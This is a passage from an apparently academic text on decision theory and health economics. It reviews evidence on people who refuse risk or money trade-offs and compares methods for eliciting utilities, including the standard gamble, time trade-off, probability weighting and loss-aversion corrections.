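An adviser needs to know how often real clients refuse such trades, and why. No finite set of answers can refute continuity, so surveys can provide only clues. Most surveys use trades without risk, such as money for a forest, which test continuity for bundles of goods more directly than continuity for lotteries. Suppose someone's utility is 1,000,000 for keeping a wood plus 1 for every pound they own, and nobody offers them as much as £1,000,000. They will refuse every offer for the wood, but accept a one-in-a-million risk of losing it for £2.

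### Putting a price on nature

Economists often value things that have no market price by asking people how much they would pay for them, a method called *contingent valuation*. Spash and Hanley (1994), in *Preferences, Information and Biodiversity Preservation*, used it to survey 125 students at the University of Stirling and 198 members of the public. Participants imagined that Crannoch Wood, a remnant of Scotland's ancient pine forest, faced destruction, and stated the most they would give to a trust fund to save it. Those who offered nothing explained why. Participants then said whether animals, plants or ecosystems had a right to protection whatever the cost to society.

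Of the 198 members of the public, 148 said that this right held regardless of cost. Among these, 102 offered some money and 46 refused to name an amount. Spash and Hanley conclude that the 46, or 23% of the sample, had lexicographic preferences. They would also apply the label to the 31 people who offered nothing because they thought the law should protect biodiversity, but their final estimate is about a quarter of the sample.

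Spash and Hanley partly acknowledge a problem with this reading. Someone who ranked the wood above any amount of money would give everything they had to save it, but these people offered nothing. Their answers make more sense as a protest against the idea that a species' survival should depend on donations. A better test would be to ask how much compensation they would accept for losing the wood, since someone with that ranking would reject any sum. Spash and Hanley didn't have the funding to ask this.

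The 102 people who offered money are puzzling too, because they claimed that cost was irrelevant, yet the average offer across the whole public sample was only £8. Many participants had probably never thought about the issue. When asked what "biodiversity" suggested to them, members of the public most often gave answers such as "don't know" and "haven't a clue", and 71% were totally unfamiliar with the definition they then saw.

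Spash (1998), in *Investigating Individual Motives for Environmental Action*, considers strict lexicographic preferences unlikely, because a person who held them would rank a species above their own survival. He proposes a modified form in which people first secure a minimum standard of living and only then give nature absolute priority. This version is more believable but harder to test, because almost any offer fits it unless the researcher knows each person's minimum. A person close to their minimum would pay little or nothing, and the minimum might include a car and a television.

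An American survey by Thomas Stevens and colleagues in 1991 also put the share of lexicographic preferences at about a quarter. Spash and Hanley report that 70% of the answers fitted neither ordinary nor lexicographic preferences, and that 80% of the remaining answers fitted lexicographic ones, which gives the quarter. Stevens and colleagues expected people with lexicographic preferences to pay the same amount however much of a decline in wildlife their payment would prevent. But people who think of the payment as a donation to a good cause may also offer the same amount each time. Spash (2000), in *Ethical Motives and Charitable Contributions in Contingent Valuation*, cites a study in which people offered about the same to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from oil pollution.

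Veisten, Navrud and Valen (2006), in *Lexicographic preference in biodiversity valuation*, checked whether people who seemed unwilling to trade were consistent about it. Very few consistently gave biodiversity a high priority and clearly resisted trading it for other goods. These few offered more money than other participants and paid more when the payments were real. An absolute priority would also raise payments, but it should raise them to the limit of what people can afford. Veisten and colleagues think most of these people simply value biodiversity very highly. Their study is better evidence than the earlier surveys because they checked answers against each other and against actual payments.

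### Choices decided by one attribute

In a *choice experiment*, people choose repeatedly between options that differ in several attributes, usually including cost. Researchers then estimate how much weight people give each attribute. Some people seem to base their choices on one attribute alone.

Campbell, Hutchinson and Scarpa (2006), in *Lexicographic Preferences in Discrete Choice Experiments*, studied plans to improve the Irish countryside. Each plan involved no action, some action or a lot of action on wildlife habitats, rivers and lakes, hedgerows and pastures, for €15 to €80 a year in tax. After making their choices, 564 people said which attributes they had considered. About a fifth had considered only one, most often rivers and lakes, and 31% had ignored the cost.

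The second figure matters most for the results. Economists estimate willingness to pay by dividing the weight of an improvement by the weight of cost. People who ignore cost pull its estimated weight towards zero, which inflates every value. Campbell and colleagues therefore estimated a second model that gave no weight to any attribute a person had ignored. The average values, in euros per person per year, fell by more than half:

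| A lot of action on | Standard model | Model allowing for ignored attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Rivers and lakes | 548 | 242 |
| Wildlife habitats | 259 | 92 |
| Pastures | 251 | 90 |
| Hedgerows | 161 | 53 |

The lower values are more plausible, though most still exceed €80, the highest price anyone saw. Whether they are correct depends on why people ignored the cost. Some may have thought they would never have to pay, in which case their choices are weak evidence of what the improvements are worth to them. Others may have been willing to pay far more than €80, so the second model could undervalue the improvements.

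Considering only one attribute doesn't violate continuity, though Campbell and colleagues describe all this as a violation. If someone cares only about rivers, a utility function that depends only on rivers fits their choices perfectly. Someone with a lexicographic preference for rivers would also care about the other attributes, and would use them to choose between plans that were equally good for rivers.

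Killi, Nossum and Veisten (2007), in *Lexicographic answering in travel choice*, examined people's choices rather than relying only on what they said about them. In three Norwegian surveys, travellers completed sequences of six or nine choices between two trips that differed in price, travel time and one or two other attributes. Depending on the survey and the sequence, between 21% and 41% of people always chose the trip that was best on one attribute, usually price or travel time. Random answers would produce this pattern less than 5% of the time in a sequence of six choices with three attributes.

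However, few people did this consistently. Only 8.3% of the car commuters chose the fastest trip throughout all three of their sequences, and only 5.8% of people in the Oslo survey always chose the cheapest.

Killi and colleagues think the main cause was that the trips were too similar. In most cases, the best and worst levels of an attribute were only 25% above or below those of the person's usual trip. One question offered a 33-minute drive for €1.80 or a 27-minute drive for €2.26. If we ignore a difference in traffic information, anyone who values their time at more than €4.60 an hour should choose the faster drive. A person who valued it at €20 an hour would choose the faster drive in every similar question and would appear to give time absolute priority, even though a surcharge of €3 would change their mind.

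Several results support this explanation:

- People with higher incomes were more likely to choose the fastest trip every time, and bus and train passengers with lower incomes were more likely to choose the cheapest.
- Among car commuters, 77% of the one-attribute answers came from people who had earlier called the difference between the best and worst levels of that attribute "very important". Among the other commuters, the figure was 42%.
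- One-attribute answers did not become more common towards the end of the surveys, as they should have if tired people were taking shortcuts.

People may still have settled on a shortcut from the start, and in two of the surveys one-attribute answers were most common in the first sequence. But only 36% of the commuters who answered this way said a single attribute had decided their choices, so most believed they were weighing several.

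### Giving up no years of life

Health economists most often encounter refusals in the *time trade-off*, which measures the utility of a health state by how much life a person would give up to avoid it. *The EQ-5D-5L valuation study for Trinidad and Tobago* describes the EuroQol Group's version. The person chooses between ten years in the state and a shorter life in full health, and the interviewer varies the length of the shorter life until the person finds the two equally good. If someone judges seven healthy years to be as good as ten years in a wheelchair, life in a wheelchair has a utility of 0.7 for them. A different set of questions covers states that people consider worse than death, for which the lowest possible utility is −1.

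A *non-trader* gives up no time, so the health state being valued gets a utility of 1, the same as full health. *Is episodic future thinking effective in mitigating the influence of time preference in time trade-off?* reports that 8% of the answers from 150 people gave a utility of 1, while 12.6% gave the other extreme, −1. Asking one group to imagine future events vividly before answering made no significant difference to either figure.

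Some of these people may have been willing to trade a little. The smallest step in the EuroQol task is usually half a year out of ten, so the highest possible utility below 1 is 0.95. Someone who would give up only three months has a utility of 0.975 for the state, but has to choose between 0.95 and 1. This matters most for mild conditions. In the first trial of the method, with 121 people, having slight problems with walking and no other problems had an average utility of 0.946, almost exactly one step below full health (Janssen, Oppe and colleagues, 2013, *Introducing the composite time trade-off*).

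People may also dislike giving up years that the question has already granted them. In *Modifying the Composite Time Trade-Off Method to Improve Its Discriminatory Power*, Jakubczyk and colleagues interviewed 478 students in 2021 to test ways to address this. One group completed the standard task and answered extra questions about why they hadn't traded, while two other groups chose between modified alternatives. In a trial outlined by the University of Oxford, researchers plan to ask non-traders whether they would trade in smaller steps, and to add healthy years to the life with the illness instead of removing years from the healthy one. If a person refuses to give up a year but would also turn down an extra year that came with the illness, their refusal doesn't come from an absolute priority for a longer life.

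Changes of this kind can affect the scores. In *Time to tweak the TTO*, Versteegh, Attema and colleagues (2013) compared versions that added healthy years before or after the period of illness. Utilities were lower when the healthy years came after the illness, and the gap was wider for longer periods of illness. An adviser should therefore be cautious about treating a utility of 1 from one version as a fact about the person.

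Other refusals seem to reflect what people care about. The review *What Makes the Time Tradeoff Tick?* found that in studies from five independent centres, people who placed more value on prolonging life gave up fewer years. In one of these studies, people who strongly wanted to stay alive "at all costs" were reluctant to give up any. The review links this pattern to the fear of death, but *Unconscious death thoughts* (Stalmeier, Rencz and colleagues, 2026) found no relationship in online testing between unconscious thoughts of death and scores for life in a wheelchair.

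Most people will accept a shorter life to avoid something bad enough. *For Shorter or Poorer* (Decerf, Sterck and Hoy, 2025) surveyed 20,000 people in seven countries about accepting poverty in exchange for a longer life. The average and median answers both implied that people would spend at most about two years in poverty to gain one more year of life. A minority might still accept any amount of poverty to live longer, but these figures show that such a preference is not typical.

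### One pill in a billion

*Valuing life* (Chanel and Chichilnisky, 2011) reports an experiment much closer to Luce's example. In 1998, 64 members of a French research centre in quantitative economics imagined a billion identical pills, one of them lethal. In this hypothetical, they could swallow one at random and receive €152,450 if they survived. Although 84% had taken or taught graduate courses in statistics, 33 of the 64 refused. When 57 of the original group and 63 newcomers answered the same question in 2009, 77 of the 120 refused.

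The usual calculation, dividing the payment by the risk, implies that each person who refused valued their own life at more than €152 trillion, about seven times the world's annual income in 1998. Most estimates of the value of a life based on other choices lie between $1.7 million and $7 million. At a value of $5.5 million, an extra three cents would compensate for a risk of about one in 183 million.

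In their comments, three participants who refused said that the payment wasn't big enough, and another would have accepted if almost destitute, so these four did not rule out the trade at every price. Of the 57 who answered twice, 15 changed their minds, 12 of them from yes to no. Nine of the 15 had had children in the meantime, and one explained that even a tiny extra risk could have painful consequences for them. Another switched from no to yes after reflecting that everyday life involved much bigger risks for smaller rewards, which is the usual reply to Luce. The question was hypothetical, so it is uncertain how many people would actually refuse the money.

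Chanel and Chichilnisky blame *monotone continuity*, a version of continuity that the economist Kenneth Arrow used. It applies to events rather than to stated probabilities, and it concerns sequences such as floods higher than one metre, higher than two metres, and so on, where each event is contained in the one before and no flood belongs to all of them. If a person prefers option a to option b, monotone continuity requires that every such sequence eventually reach an event so remote that they would still prefer a even if a led to death whenever that event occurred. The same must hold for any outcome in place of death.

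Chichilnisky proved that this condition is equivalent to what she calls insensitivity to rare events. For any two options, there is some probability so small that changing what happens in less likely events never reverses the preference. She replaces the condition with an axiom that requires sensitivity to rare events, and adds two more, which require sensitivity to frequent events and a ranking that is linear and continuous in a different sense. Under these axioms, the score of an option is

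λ × (expected utility) + (1 − λ) × (a term that depends only on rare events)

where λ lies between 0 and 1. In the flood example, the second term could give its full weight to floods above any height, however great, so their importance would never fade to nothing.

The textbook axiom concerns three outcomes, not sequences of events, and requires only that some mixture of the best and the worst be as good as the one in between. Chichilnisky's criterion can satisfy this requirement while violating monotone continuity. Because the criterion is linear, a mixture's score is the probability-weighted average of the scores of its parts, so some mixture always matches an option in between. The criterion therefore explains a refusal of the pill only if swallowing the lethal one counts as a rare event that keeps its extra weight, and a stated chance of one in a billion doesn't establish that it does.

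For decisions with finitely many options, Chanel and Chichilnisky suggest a simpler rule, which combines expected utility with the utility of the worst possible outcome. This rule violates the textbook continuity axiom. Suppose a patient gives a weight of 0.9 to expected utility and 0.1 to the worst outcome, with utilities of 1 for full recovery, 0.95 for mild disability, 0.7 for severe disability and 0 for death. A gamble with a chance p of full recovery and otherwise death scores 0.9p, which is always below the 0.95 for certain mild disability. She will accept no risk of death, however small, to avoid mild disability, but she will accept a risk of up to 22% to avoid severe disability, because 0.9 × 0.78 is just above 0.7.

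This is more realistic than a lexicographic preference for survival, which would rule out both risks. Chanel and Chichilnisky make a similar point about patients who would take a dangerous medicine for an otherwise incurable cancer. But the rule also violates independence. The patient prefers certain mild disability to a 99% chance of full recovery, by 0.95 to 0.891. If both options also carried a 50% chance of death, she would prefer the gamble, by 0.4455 to 0.4275, because death would then be the worst outcome either way. An adviser who observed only her refusal couldn't tell whether she was following this rule, giving survival absolute priority, or valuing it very highly.

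### Four readings of a refusal

When a client accepts no risk of death to avoid mild disability, she may be giving survival absolute priority, valuing it very highly, protesting against the question or taking a shortcut. Further questions can help to tell these apart:

| Reading | Answer that would support it | What the adviser should record |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute priority | She still refuses when the risk is far smaller and the alternative is much worse than mild disability | Survival and quality of life as separate numbers, with survival compared first |
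| Very high value | She accepts once the risk is small enough | Her switching probability, which may be 0.999 or higher |
| Protest | She objects to the question itself, or to who is asking her to pay or take the risk | Nothing yet; the adviser should find another way to ask |
| Shortcut | She takes the sure outcome even when the "gamble" guarantees full recovery | Nothing yet; the adviser should explain the task and start again |

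These answers are only indications, because a client who refuses at one in a billion might accept at one in a trillion, and few people can tell such risks apart. A patient who follows the combined rule above also falls between the first two rows, refusing every risk when the alternative is mild disability but accepting some risk when it is severe.

Recording a utility of 1 without asking further can lead to bad advice, although it would not change the recommendation in the earlier example. There, mild disability has a utility of 0.95, and treatment A also scores 0.95. Recording the disability as 1 raises A's score to 0.97, because A leads to mild disability 40% of the time. The adviser would still correctly prefer A to treatment B, which scores 0.94.

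Suppose a third treatment offers a 96% chance of full recovery and a 4% chance of death. It scores 0.96, so a patient whose true utility for mild disability is 0.95 should choose it over A. An adviser who had recorded that utility as 1 would recommend A instead. A is the right choice for a patient who puts survival first, because it cannot kill her. If a patient would give up three months in ten years to avoid mild disability, her utility for it is 0.975 and the two treatments tie at 0.96. Rounding her utility down to 0.95 would then favour the third treatment, and rounding it up to 1 would favour A.

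## Comparisons of elicitation methods on the same people

If a client obeys the axioms, every valid method of questioning yields the same utility function, apart from response error and the arbitrary choice of zero and unit. Lipman (2020), in *Decisions About Health*, calls this procedural invariance. Researchers can test it by asking the same people several kinds of question. The resulting functions usually differ, often by enough to change a recommendation.

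A method is valid in this sense if it would recover the right utilities from anyone who obeyed the axioms. Rating scales don't meet this standard. Wakker and Deneffe (1996) point out in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* that people who maximise expected utility have no particular reason to rate outcomes in proportion to their utilities. Someone might rate an outcome at 70 out of 100 and still prefer it to a 90% chance of the best outcome.

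### Four ways to ask

Suppose that the outcomes are years of healthy life, with a utility of 0 for immediate death and 1 for 40 years. An adviser could use any of four methods:

- The probability-equivalent method, or standard gamble, fixes the outcomes and varies the probability. If y ∼ [p : best, 1 − p : worst], then u(y) = p. For example, if 15 years for certain is as good as a 60% chance of 40 years, with death otherwise, then 15 years has a utility of 0.6.
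- The certainty-equivalent method fixes the probability and varies the sure outcome. If c ∼ [p : best, 1 − p : worst], then u(c) = p. If 12 years for certain is as good as an even chance of 40 years or death, then 12 years has a utility of 0.5.
- The lottery-equivalent method compares two lotteries. If [q : y, 1 − q : worst] ∼ [r : best, 1 − r : worst], then u(y) = r/q. If a 50% chance of 15 years is as good as a 30% chance of 40 years, then 15 years has a utility of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.
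- The trade-off method asks how much one outcome of a gamble must improve to make up for a fixed worsening of the other. Let g be a better outcome than b. If [p : x₁, 1 − p : b] ∼ [p : x₀, 1 − p : g] and [p : x₂, 1 − p : b] ∼ [p : x₁, 1 − p : g], then u(x₂) − u(x₁) = u(x₁) − u(x₀), because both improvements make up for the same drop from g to b.

### Disagreements between the methods

The certainty equivalent and the standard gamble are easy to check against each other. Someone who says that a certain 12 years of life is as good as a 50% chance of 40 years and a 50% chance of death should answer 50% when asked later what chance of 40 years, with death otherwise, is as good as a certain 12. Hershey and Schoemaker (1985), in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, linked pairs of questions this way in four experiments, using gains and losses and both orders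 of asking. They found serious inconsistencies in all four. The standard gamble tends to give the higher utility, so a typical answer to the second question would be above 50%.

McCord and de Neufville (1986) noted in *Lottery Equivalents* that the certainty-equivalent method gives different utility functions for the same person depending on the probability used in the questions. They attributed this to the certainty effect and proposed the lottery-equivalent method as a remedy because it never offers a sure outcome.

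Wakker and Deneffe compared three methods. The 54 people in their first experiment were economics PhD students, psychology students or medical residents. They imagined that they had one of two diseases and had to choose an operation before learning which. With the usual operation, they would live 5 years if they had disease 1 and 6 years if they had disease 2. With the new operation, they would live 2 years if they had disease 1. They stated how many years they would need to live with the new operation if they had disease 2 for the two operations to be equally good. That answer replaced the 6 years in the next question, and so on until each person had given four answers.

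These answers divide the range from 6 years to the fourth answer into four steps of equal utility. The participants then answered certainty-equivalent questions over the same range, and 20 of them also answered standard gambles about their own trade-off answers. The averages, with 6 years at utility 0 and the fourth answer (31.5 years on average) at utility 1, were as follows:

| | Utility 0.25 | Utility 0.50 | Utility 0.75 |
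|---|---|---|---|
| Years, by the trade-off method | 11.3 | 17.0 | 23.1 |
| Years, by the certainty-equivalent method | 10.1 | 15.2 | 21.4 |
| Standard gamble answer for the trade-off years | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.88 |

Under expected utility, the first two rows would match, and the standard gamble answers would be 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. All six differences were statistically significant. The gap is widest for the standard gamble, where 11.3 years is more than halfway up the scale, compared with a quarter of the way up under the trade-off method.

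In the second experiment, 42 finance researchers and economics students chose between investments whose returns depended on an election. Here the trade-off and certainty-equivalent methods nearly agreed. They put the halfway point in utility at 48% and 46% of the way from the lowest amount of money to the highest, and the difference was not significant. The standard gamble answers were again too high, at 0.36, 0.56 and 0.79.

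An adviser who used only standard gambles would conclude that extra years of life lose their value faster than extra money does. The trade-off answers show no significant difference. Wakker and Deneffe therefore argue that people's utilities for years and money have a similar shape, and that people depart further from expected utility when their lives are at stake.

The evidence for that conclusion is modest. The trade-off questions always came first, because the other questions depended on their answers. The analysis of the life-duration experiment left out 13 of the 54 people, five of them because their answers implied that they preferred less to more. Across both experiments, 16 people added the same amount each time in the trade-off questions. Some may value each extra year or thousand equally, but others may have been saving effort.

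### One health state, five utilities

A later experiment shows how much the methods can differ for a single outcome. In *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*, Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005) asked 65 economics students at the University of Murcia five kinds of question, in separate sessions at least a week apart. One health state involved some problems with walking and self-care, moderate pain and moderate anxiety. The table shows the median answers for 24 years in this state. The utilities are calculated from those medians, assuming each year of life counts equally. In every gamble, the alternative to the stated outcome is death.

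| Question | Median answer | Implied utility |
|---|---|---|
| What chance of 24 healthy years is as good as 24 years in the state? | 68% | 0.68 |
| At the chance you just gave, how many healthy years would make the gamble as good as 24 years in the state? | 28 years | 0.79 |
| How many years in the state are as good as that chance of 24 healthy years? | 27 years | 0.60 |
| What chance of 24 healthy years is as good as a 35% chance of 24 years in the state? | 17% | 0.49 |
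| A 35% chance of how many healthy years is as good as a 35% chance of 24 years in the state? | 11 years | 0.46 |

The answers of 28 and 27 years should both have been 24, because each person had already said that 24 years in the state was as good as that chance of 24 healthy years. This check doesn't depend on how people value extra years.

The three questions that involve a sure outcome gave higher utilities than the two that compare lotteries, which did not differ significantly from each other. This fits the finding in *Uncertainty Equivalents* that expected utility performs well when no outcome is certain. The agreement between the two lottery methods doesn't prove that 0.46 or 0.49 is the right number, since both methods can share an error. When Bleichrodt and colleagues dropped the assumption that each year counts equally and fitted a curve instead, even these two methods differed significantly.

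### Standard gamble and time trade-off

Health economists measure the utility of a health state with either the standard gamble or the time trade-off, in which people state how many healthy years are as good as ten years in that state. For both methods, they usually assume that utility is the number of years multiplied by a quality score.

Lipman and Pachur (2023), in *Decision processes underlying health state valuation*, tested both methods online with 167 people in the United Kingdom. The average utilities were as follows:

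| Health state | Time trade-off | Standard gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Wheelchair | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Arthritis | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Depression | 0.51 | 0.56 |

The standard gamble gave the higher utility for every state, as it usually does. Even small gaps like these can matter. In the earlier treatment example, lowering the patient's utility for mild disability from 0.95 to 0.91 would change the advice.

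The usual explanation for the gap between time trade-off and standard gamble utilities is that each method has its own bias. In the time trade-off, people give up years at the end of life, and they do so more readily if they care less about the distant future, which lowers the utility. The standard gamble avoids this bias because the length of life is the same in both options. But people tend to give a small risk of death more weight than its probability warrants, which raises the utility. According to Lipman and Pachur, the gap shrinks or disappears when researchers measure and correct for these biases.

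People may also pay most attention to whatever they have to trade. Lipman and Pachur hid each piece of information behind a box that participants had to click, and timed how long each box stayed open. In the standard gamble, people spent relatively more time on probabilities and health states than on durations. In the time trade-off, they spent slightly more time on durations than on health states. People who concentrated on durations in the time trade-off gave higher utilities, as if they were more reluctant to give up years.

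The correlation was only 0.14, and the study doesn't show that attention caused the reluctance. People who already care most about a long life would also look longest at the number of years. An experiment that randomly assigned what people attended to could separate the two explanations.

### How probability weighting distorts the answers

The standard gamble equation assumes that people treat a 95% chance as 95%. Under probability weighting, they treat a probability p as if it were some other number, w(p). If someone is indifferent between mild disability and a gamble with probability p of full recovery, their utility for mild disability is therefore w(p), not p.

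Tversky and Kahneman proposed a formula for these weights in 1992:

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

If γ is 1, w(p) = p and there is no distortion. Their median estimate for gains was 0.61, which means people overweight small chances and underweight large ones. A 5% chance counts as about 13%, a 50% chance as 42% and a 95% chance as 79%. Between 30% and 40%, people treat the chance roughly as stated.

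The patient in the treatment example gave answers of 0.95 for mild disability and 0.70 for severe disability. If she weights probabilities by this formula, her utilities are about 0.79 and 0.53. Treatment A then scores

0.50 + 0.40 × 0.79 + 0.10 × 0.53 ≈ 0.87

and not 0.95. Treatment B still scores 0.94, because it involves only full recovery and death, so the advice changes from A to B. This illustration leaves out loss aversion, which would lower A's score further.

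Probability weighting also explains why the certainty-equivalent method gives different results at different probabilities. An adviser who uses even chances assigns a utility of 0.5 to an outcome that should have 0.42, while one who uses chances of about a third makes almost no error. The lottery-equivalent method replaces p with a ratio of two weights, w(r)/w(q). The errors in the two weights partly cancel if r and q are close, but rarely completely.

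### Reference points and loss aversion

Probability weighting can't explain the inconsistencies in Hershey and Schoemaker's linked questions. Both questions compare the same sure outcome with the same gamble and differ only in which part the person has to fill in, so a person who treats 50% as 42% should do so both times.

Hershey and Schoemaker considered several explanations, including response error, anchoring and regret, and favoured one in which the question changes the *reference point*, the position from which people measure gains and losses. Sugden (2022), in *Debiasing or regularisation?*, illustrates this with a prize winner who can choose €100 for sure or an even chance of €250 or nothing. A winner who has just heard the news may see both €100 and €250 as gains. But someone who already thinks of the €100 as theirs will see the gamble as a chance to gain €150 or lose €100. Most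 people show *loss aversion*, meaning losses affect them more than gains of the same size, so the gamble looks worse from the second position.

A standard gamble states the sure outcome and holds it fixed, which makes it a natural reference point. Suppose that the patient takes mild disability, with utility u, as hers already. The gamble then offers a gain of 1 − u if she recovers and a loss of u if she dies. If losses count λ times as much as gains, and she takes the probabilities at face value, she is indifferent when

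p(1 − u) = λ(1 − p)u

so that

u = p / [p + λ(1 − p)].

Tversky and Kahneman's median estimate of λ was 2.25. With that value, an answer of 0.95 corresponds to a utility of about 0.89. Adding probability weighting, with their exponent of 0.69 for losses, lowers that utility to 0.76 and converts an answer of 0.70 to a utility of 0.42. Treatment A then scores about 0.85.

In a certainty-equivalent question, the person has to state the sure outcome, so it is less likely to serve as a reference point. Earlier results from the same research group suggest that, in that case, people in health experiments see every outcome as a gain over death. Loss aversion would therefore raise the utilities from standard gambles but not those from certainty equivalents, as experiments usually find.

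Morrison (2000), in *Expected Utility and the Endowment Effect*, tested the idea more directly with 28 students in Nottingham. The students imagined injuries from a road accident and stated the risk of death at which an operation would be as good as living with the injury. Each student's gamble then became the starting point of a certainty-equivalent question. A week later, they chose between the starting point of each question and their answer to it. If they were truly indifferent between the two, their choices should have split evenly or shown no preference.

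In ten of the 12 comparisons, students significantly preferred their own answers to the options those answers were supposed to match. For example, their answers to the two questions produced a sure outcome that should have been exactly as good as losing the use of their arms and legs, but 25 of the 28 preferred that outcome and none preferred the injury. This could be explained by people demanding too much in exchange for whatever they start with, first when giving up the injury for a gamble and again when giving up the gamble. The main exception was the loss of a leg, where slightly more students preferred the injury than preferred the gamble they had called equally good. With 28 students, the study can establish the direction of the effect better than its size.

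### Why the weights cancel in the trade-off method

The trade-off method removes probability weighting without measuring it. Let w be the weight that a person gives to the branch with the outcomes x₀, x₁ and x₂, and 1 − w the weight of the other branch. The first indifference implies

w·u(x₁) + (1 − w)·u(b) = w·u(x₀) + (1 − w)·u(g)

which rearranges to

w[u(x₁) − u(x₀)] = (1 − w)[u(g) − u(b)].

The second indifference gives

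w[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] = (1 − w)[u(g) − u(b)].

The right-hand sides are identical, so the left-hand sides are equal, and dividing by w leaves u(x₂) − u(x₁) = u(x₁) − u(x₀). The adviser never needs to know w, which is why Wakker and Deneffe could leave the probabilities of the two diseases vague. They suggest that an adviser could even describe a chance as "probably", provided the client takes the word to mean the same thing throughout.

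The weight must stay the same from question to question. In prospect theory, it depends on whether a branch holds the better or the worse outcome, so the adviser should keep b and g either both below or both above all the x values. The life-duration experiment did this, with 2 and 5 years in one branch and at least 6 in the other. If a person sees the drop from g to b as a loss and exaggerates it, the exaggeration also cancels, as long as it is the same in every question.

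The method has several costs:

- It takes more questions. Finding three utilities between the ends of the scale took four answers in the experiments, one more than the other methods need. Each question also involves two gambles, which participants found harder to understand at first.
- Errors carry over, because each answer becomes part of the next question. If the errors are independent and equally large on average, the ninth value will be about three times as inaccurate as the first.
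- The adviser can't choose where the scale ends. Four people in the life-duration experiment reached a point where no number of extra years would have been enough.
- The outcomes must be adjustable. The method suits money and years of life, but there is no obvious way to improve mild disability by just enough to balance a drop in another branch.

The last point limits its use for the patient in the treatment example. Her adviser could use the trade-off method to measure how she values years of life, then ask her how many healthy years would be as good as a longer life with each disability. That avoids probabilities but adds the assumptions of the time trade-off.

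The method makes errors easier to find. If moving from 6 years to 17 makes up for a drop in something else, then moving from 11.3 years to 23.1 should make up for the same drop, because each move covers two of the equal steps. An adviser can ask the client about the second move and revisit the answers with them if they clash.

### Correcting the answers

Another option is to keep the familiar questions and adjust the answers. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, proposed using prospect theory to work out utilities from a client's answers, then expected utility to choose between the options. The calculation for the patient above follows their proposal. It uses the weights and loss aversion to turn 0.95 into 0.76, then scores treatment A with the stated probabilities and no extra weight for losses.

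They recommend this only when an adviser can't go back to the client to discuss the inconsistencies. As Sugden notes, they call it a "quick and dirty" substitute for that discussion, and they attribute the inconsistencies to the questions rather than to irrational clients. In their own experiment, the correction removed the differences between the standard gamble and the certainty equivalent.

The correction did less well in the Murcia experiment. Without it, between six and nine of the ten possible pairs of methods differed significantly, depending on the health state and the number of years. With Tversky and Kahneman's median values, between four and seven pairs differed. When Bleichrodt and colleagues fitted the values to the students' own answers, between one and four did. But they chose those values to make the five methods agree as closely as possible, so some improvement was inevitable.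 A stricter test would fit the values on some questions and check them on others.

For the health state in the table above, the standard gamble gave a utility of 0.68 and the lottery equivalent gave 0.49. Applying the median values lowers the first to about 0.40 and raises the second to about 0.70, so the correction reverses the gap and widens it. Bleichrodt and colleagues suspect that their students overweighted small chances less than the formula predicts. *Uncertainty Equivalents* gives a more basic reason to doubt the correction, because Andreoni and Sprenger's results strongly reject prospect theory's probability weighting and fit a direct preference for certainty better.

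Even if the median values were right on average, they could be wrong for a particular client. Suppose the patient takes probabilities at face value and has no loss aversion. Then her utility for mild disability really is 0.95, and A is the better treatment for her. The correction would lower the estimate to 0.76 and wrongly make B look better.

Small differences between people can also change the advice. With probability weighting alone, treatments A and B tie when γ is about 0.9. In the Murcia experiment, the median fitted value of γ for gains ranged from 0.73 to 0.95 across the health states and durations, a range that includes values favouring either treatment. An adviser would need to measure the patient's own weighting, which takes many more questions.

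A further objection applies even if the adviser measures everything correctly. Thoma (2023), in *Merely Means Paternalist?*, doubts that the corrected utility captures only how much a person values each outcome. If it does, she argues, the correction forces people to be risk-neutral in pursuing what they value, and expected utility theory doesn't require that. Someone may consider mild disability about three-quarters as good as full recovery and still accept only a very small risk of death to avoid it. That person can satisfy all the axioms with a utility of 0.95 for mild disability, which reflects both how good they consider the outcome and their caution about risk.

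The treatment example shows how much the correction can override. Suppose again that the patient weights probabilities by the formula, with γ at 0.61, and sees every outcome as a gain over death. Prospect theory applies the weights to the chance of getting an outcome or something better. This gives weights of 0.421 for full recovery, 0.291 for mild disability and 0.288 for severe disability under treatment A, which she would value at

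0.421 + 0.291 × 0.793 + 0.288 × 0.534 ≈ 0.81.

She would value treatment B at w(0.94), or about 0.77, so she would choose A if the adviser asked her which treatment she wanted. Correcting the calculation changes the recommendation from A to B.

Li, Li and Wakker (2013), in *If nudge cannot be applied*, argue that advisers can't always avoid overriding a client's stated preference for the client's own good. The argument for overriding the patient is that she chooses A only because she treats a 94% chance of recovery as if it were 77%, which looks like a factual mistake. But she may understand the probability and choose A because she cares a great deal about ruling out death.

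Sugden thinks the correction is easier to defend when it is used for public decisions. A health service has to choose between treatments for thousands of people using survey answers that contradict one another, and citizens can reasonably expect it to apply one consistent standard. It can correct the answers for that purpose without claiming to have found anyone's true preferences. He doesn't think private citizens have the same duty to be consistent. Someone who prefers the sure outcome in one version of a question and the gamble in another may have no settled preference that a correction could recover.

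An adviser with a single patient can at least calculate the scores with and without the correction. If the patient were choosing between A and a treatment with an 80% chance of full recovery and a 20% chance of death, A would score higher either way, at 0.95 or 0.85 against 0.80. Against treatment B, the recommendation depends on the correction, so the adviser should show her both treatments and ask which she prefers and why.

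## Experiments that let people revise choices that break an axiom

When a client's answers break an axiom, an adviser needs to know whether the client considers that a mistake. If the patient in the treatment example sees that two of her answers about mild disability conflict and withdraws one, the adviser can use the other. If she understands the conflict and stands by both answers, no utility function fits her preferences, and the adviser may have to respect them as they are.

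In Paris in 1952, Allais asked Savage to choose between some lotteries, and Savage's choices broke the sure-thing principle, the counterpart of independence in his own theory. Savage thought it over, reversed a preference and concluded that he had corrected an error. Allais thought the original choices were reasonable.

### Arguing with people about their choices

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, trace such experiments back to Kenneth MacCrimmon, who discussed several axioms freely with his participants in 1968. In 1974, Tversky and the psychologist Paul Slovic gave 29 people a version of Allais's problem, then an argument against whatever they had chosen. When people chose again, many still broke the sure-thing principle. However, the sample was small and the prizes were hypothetical.

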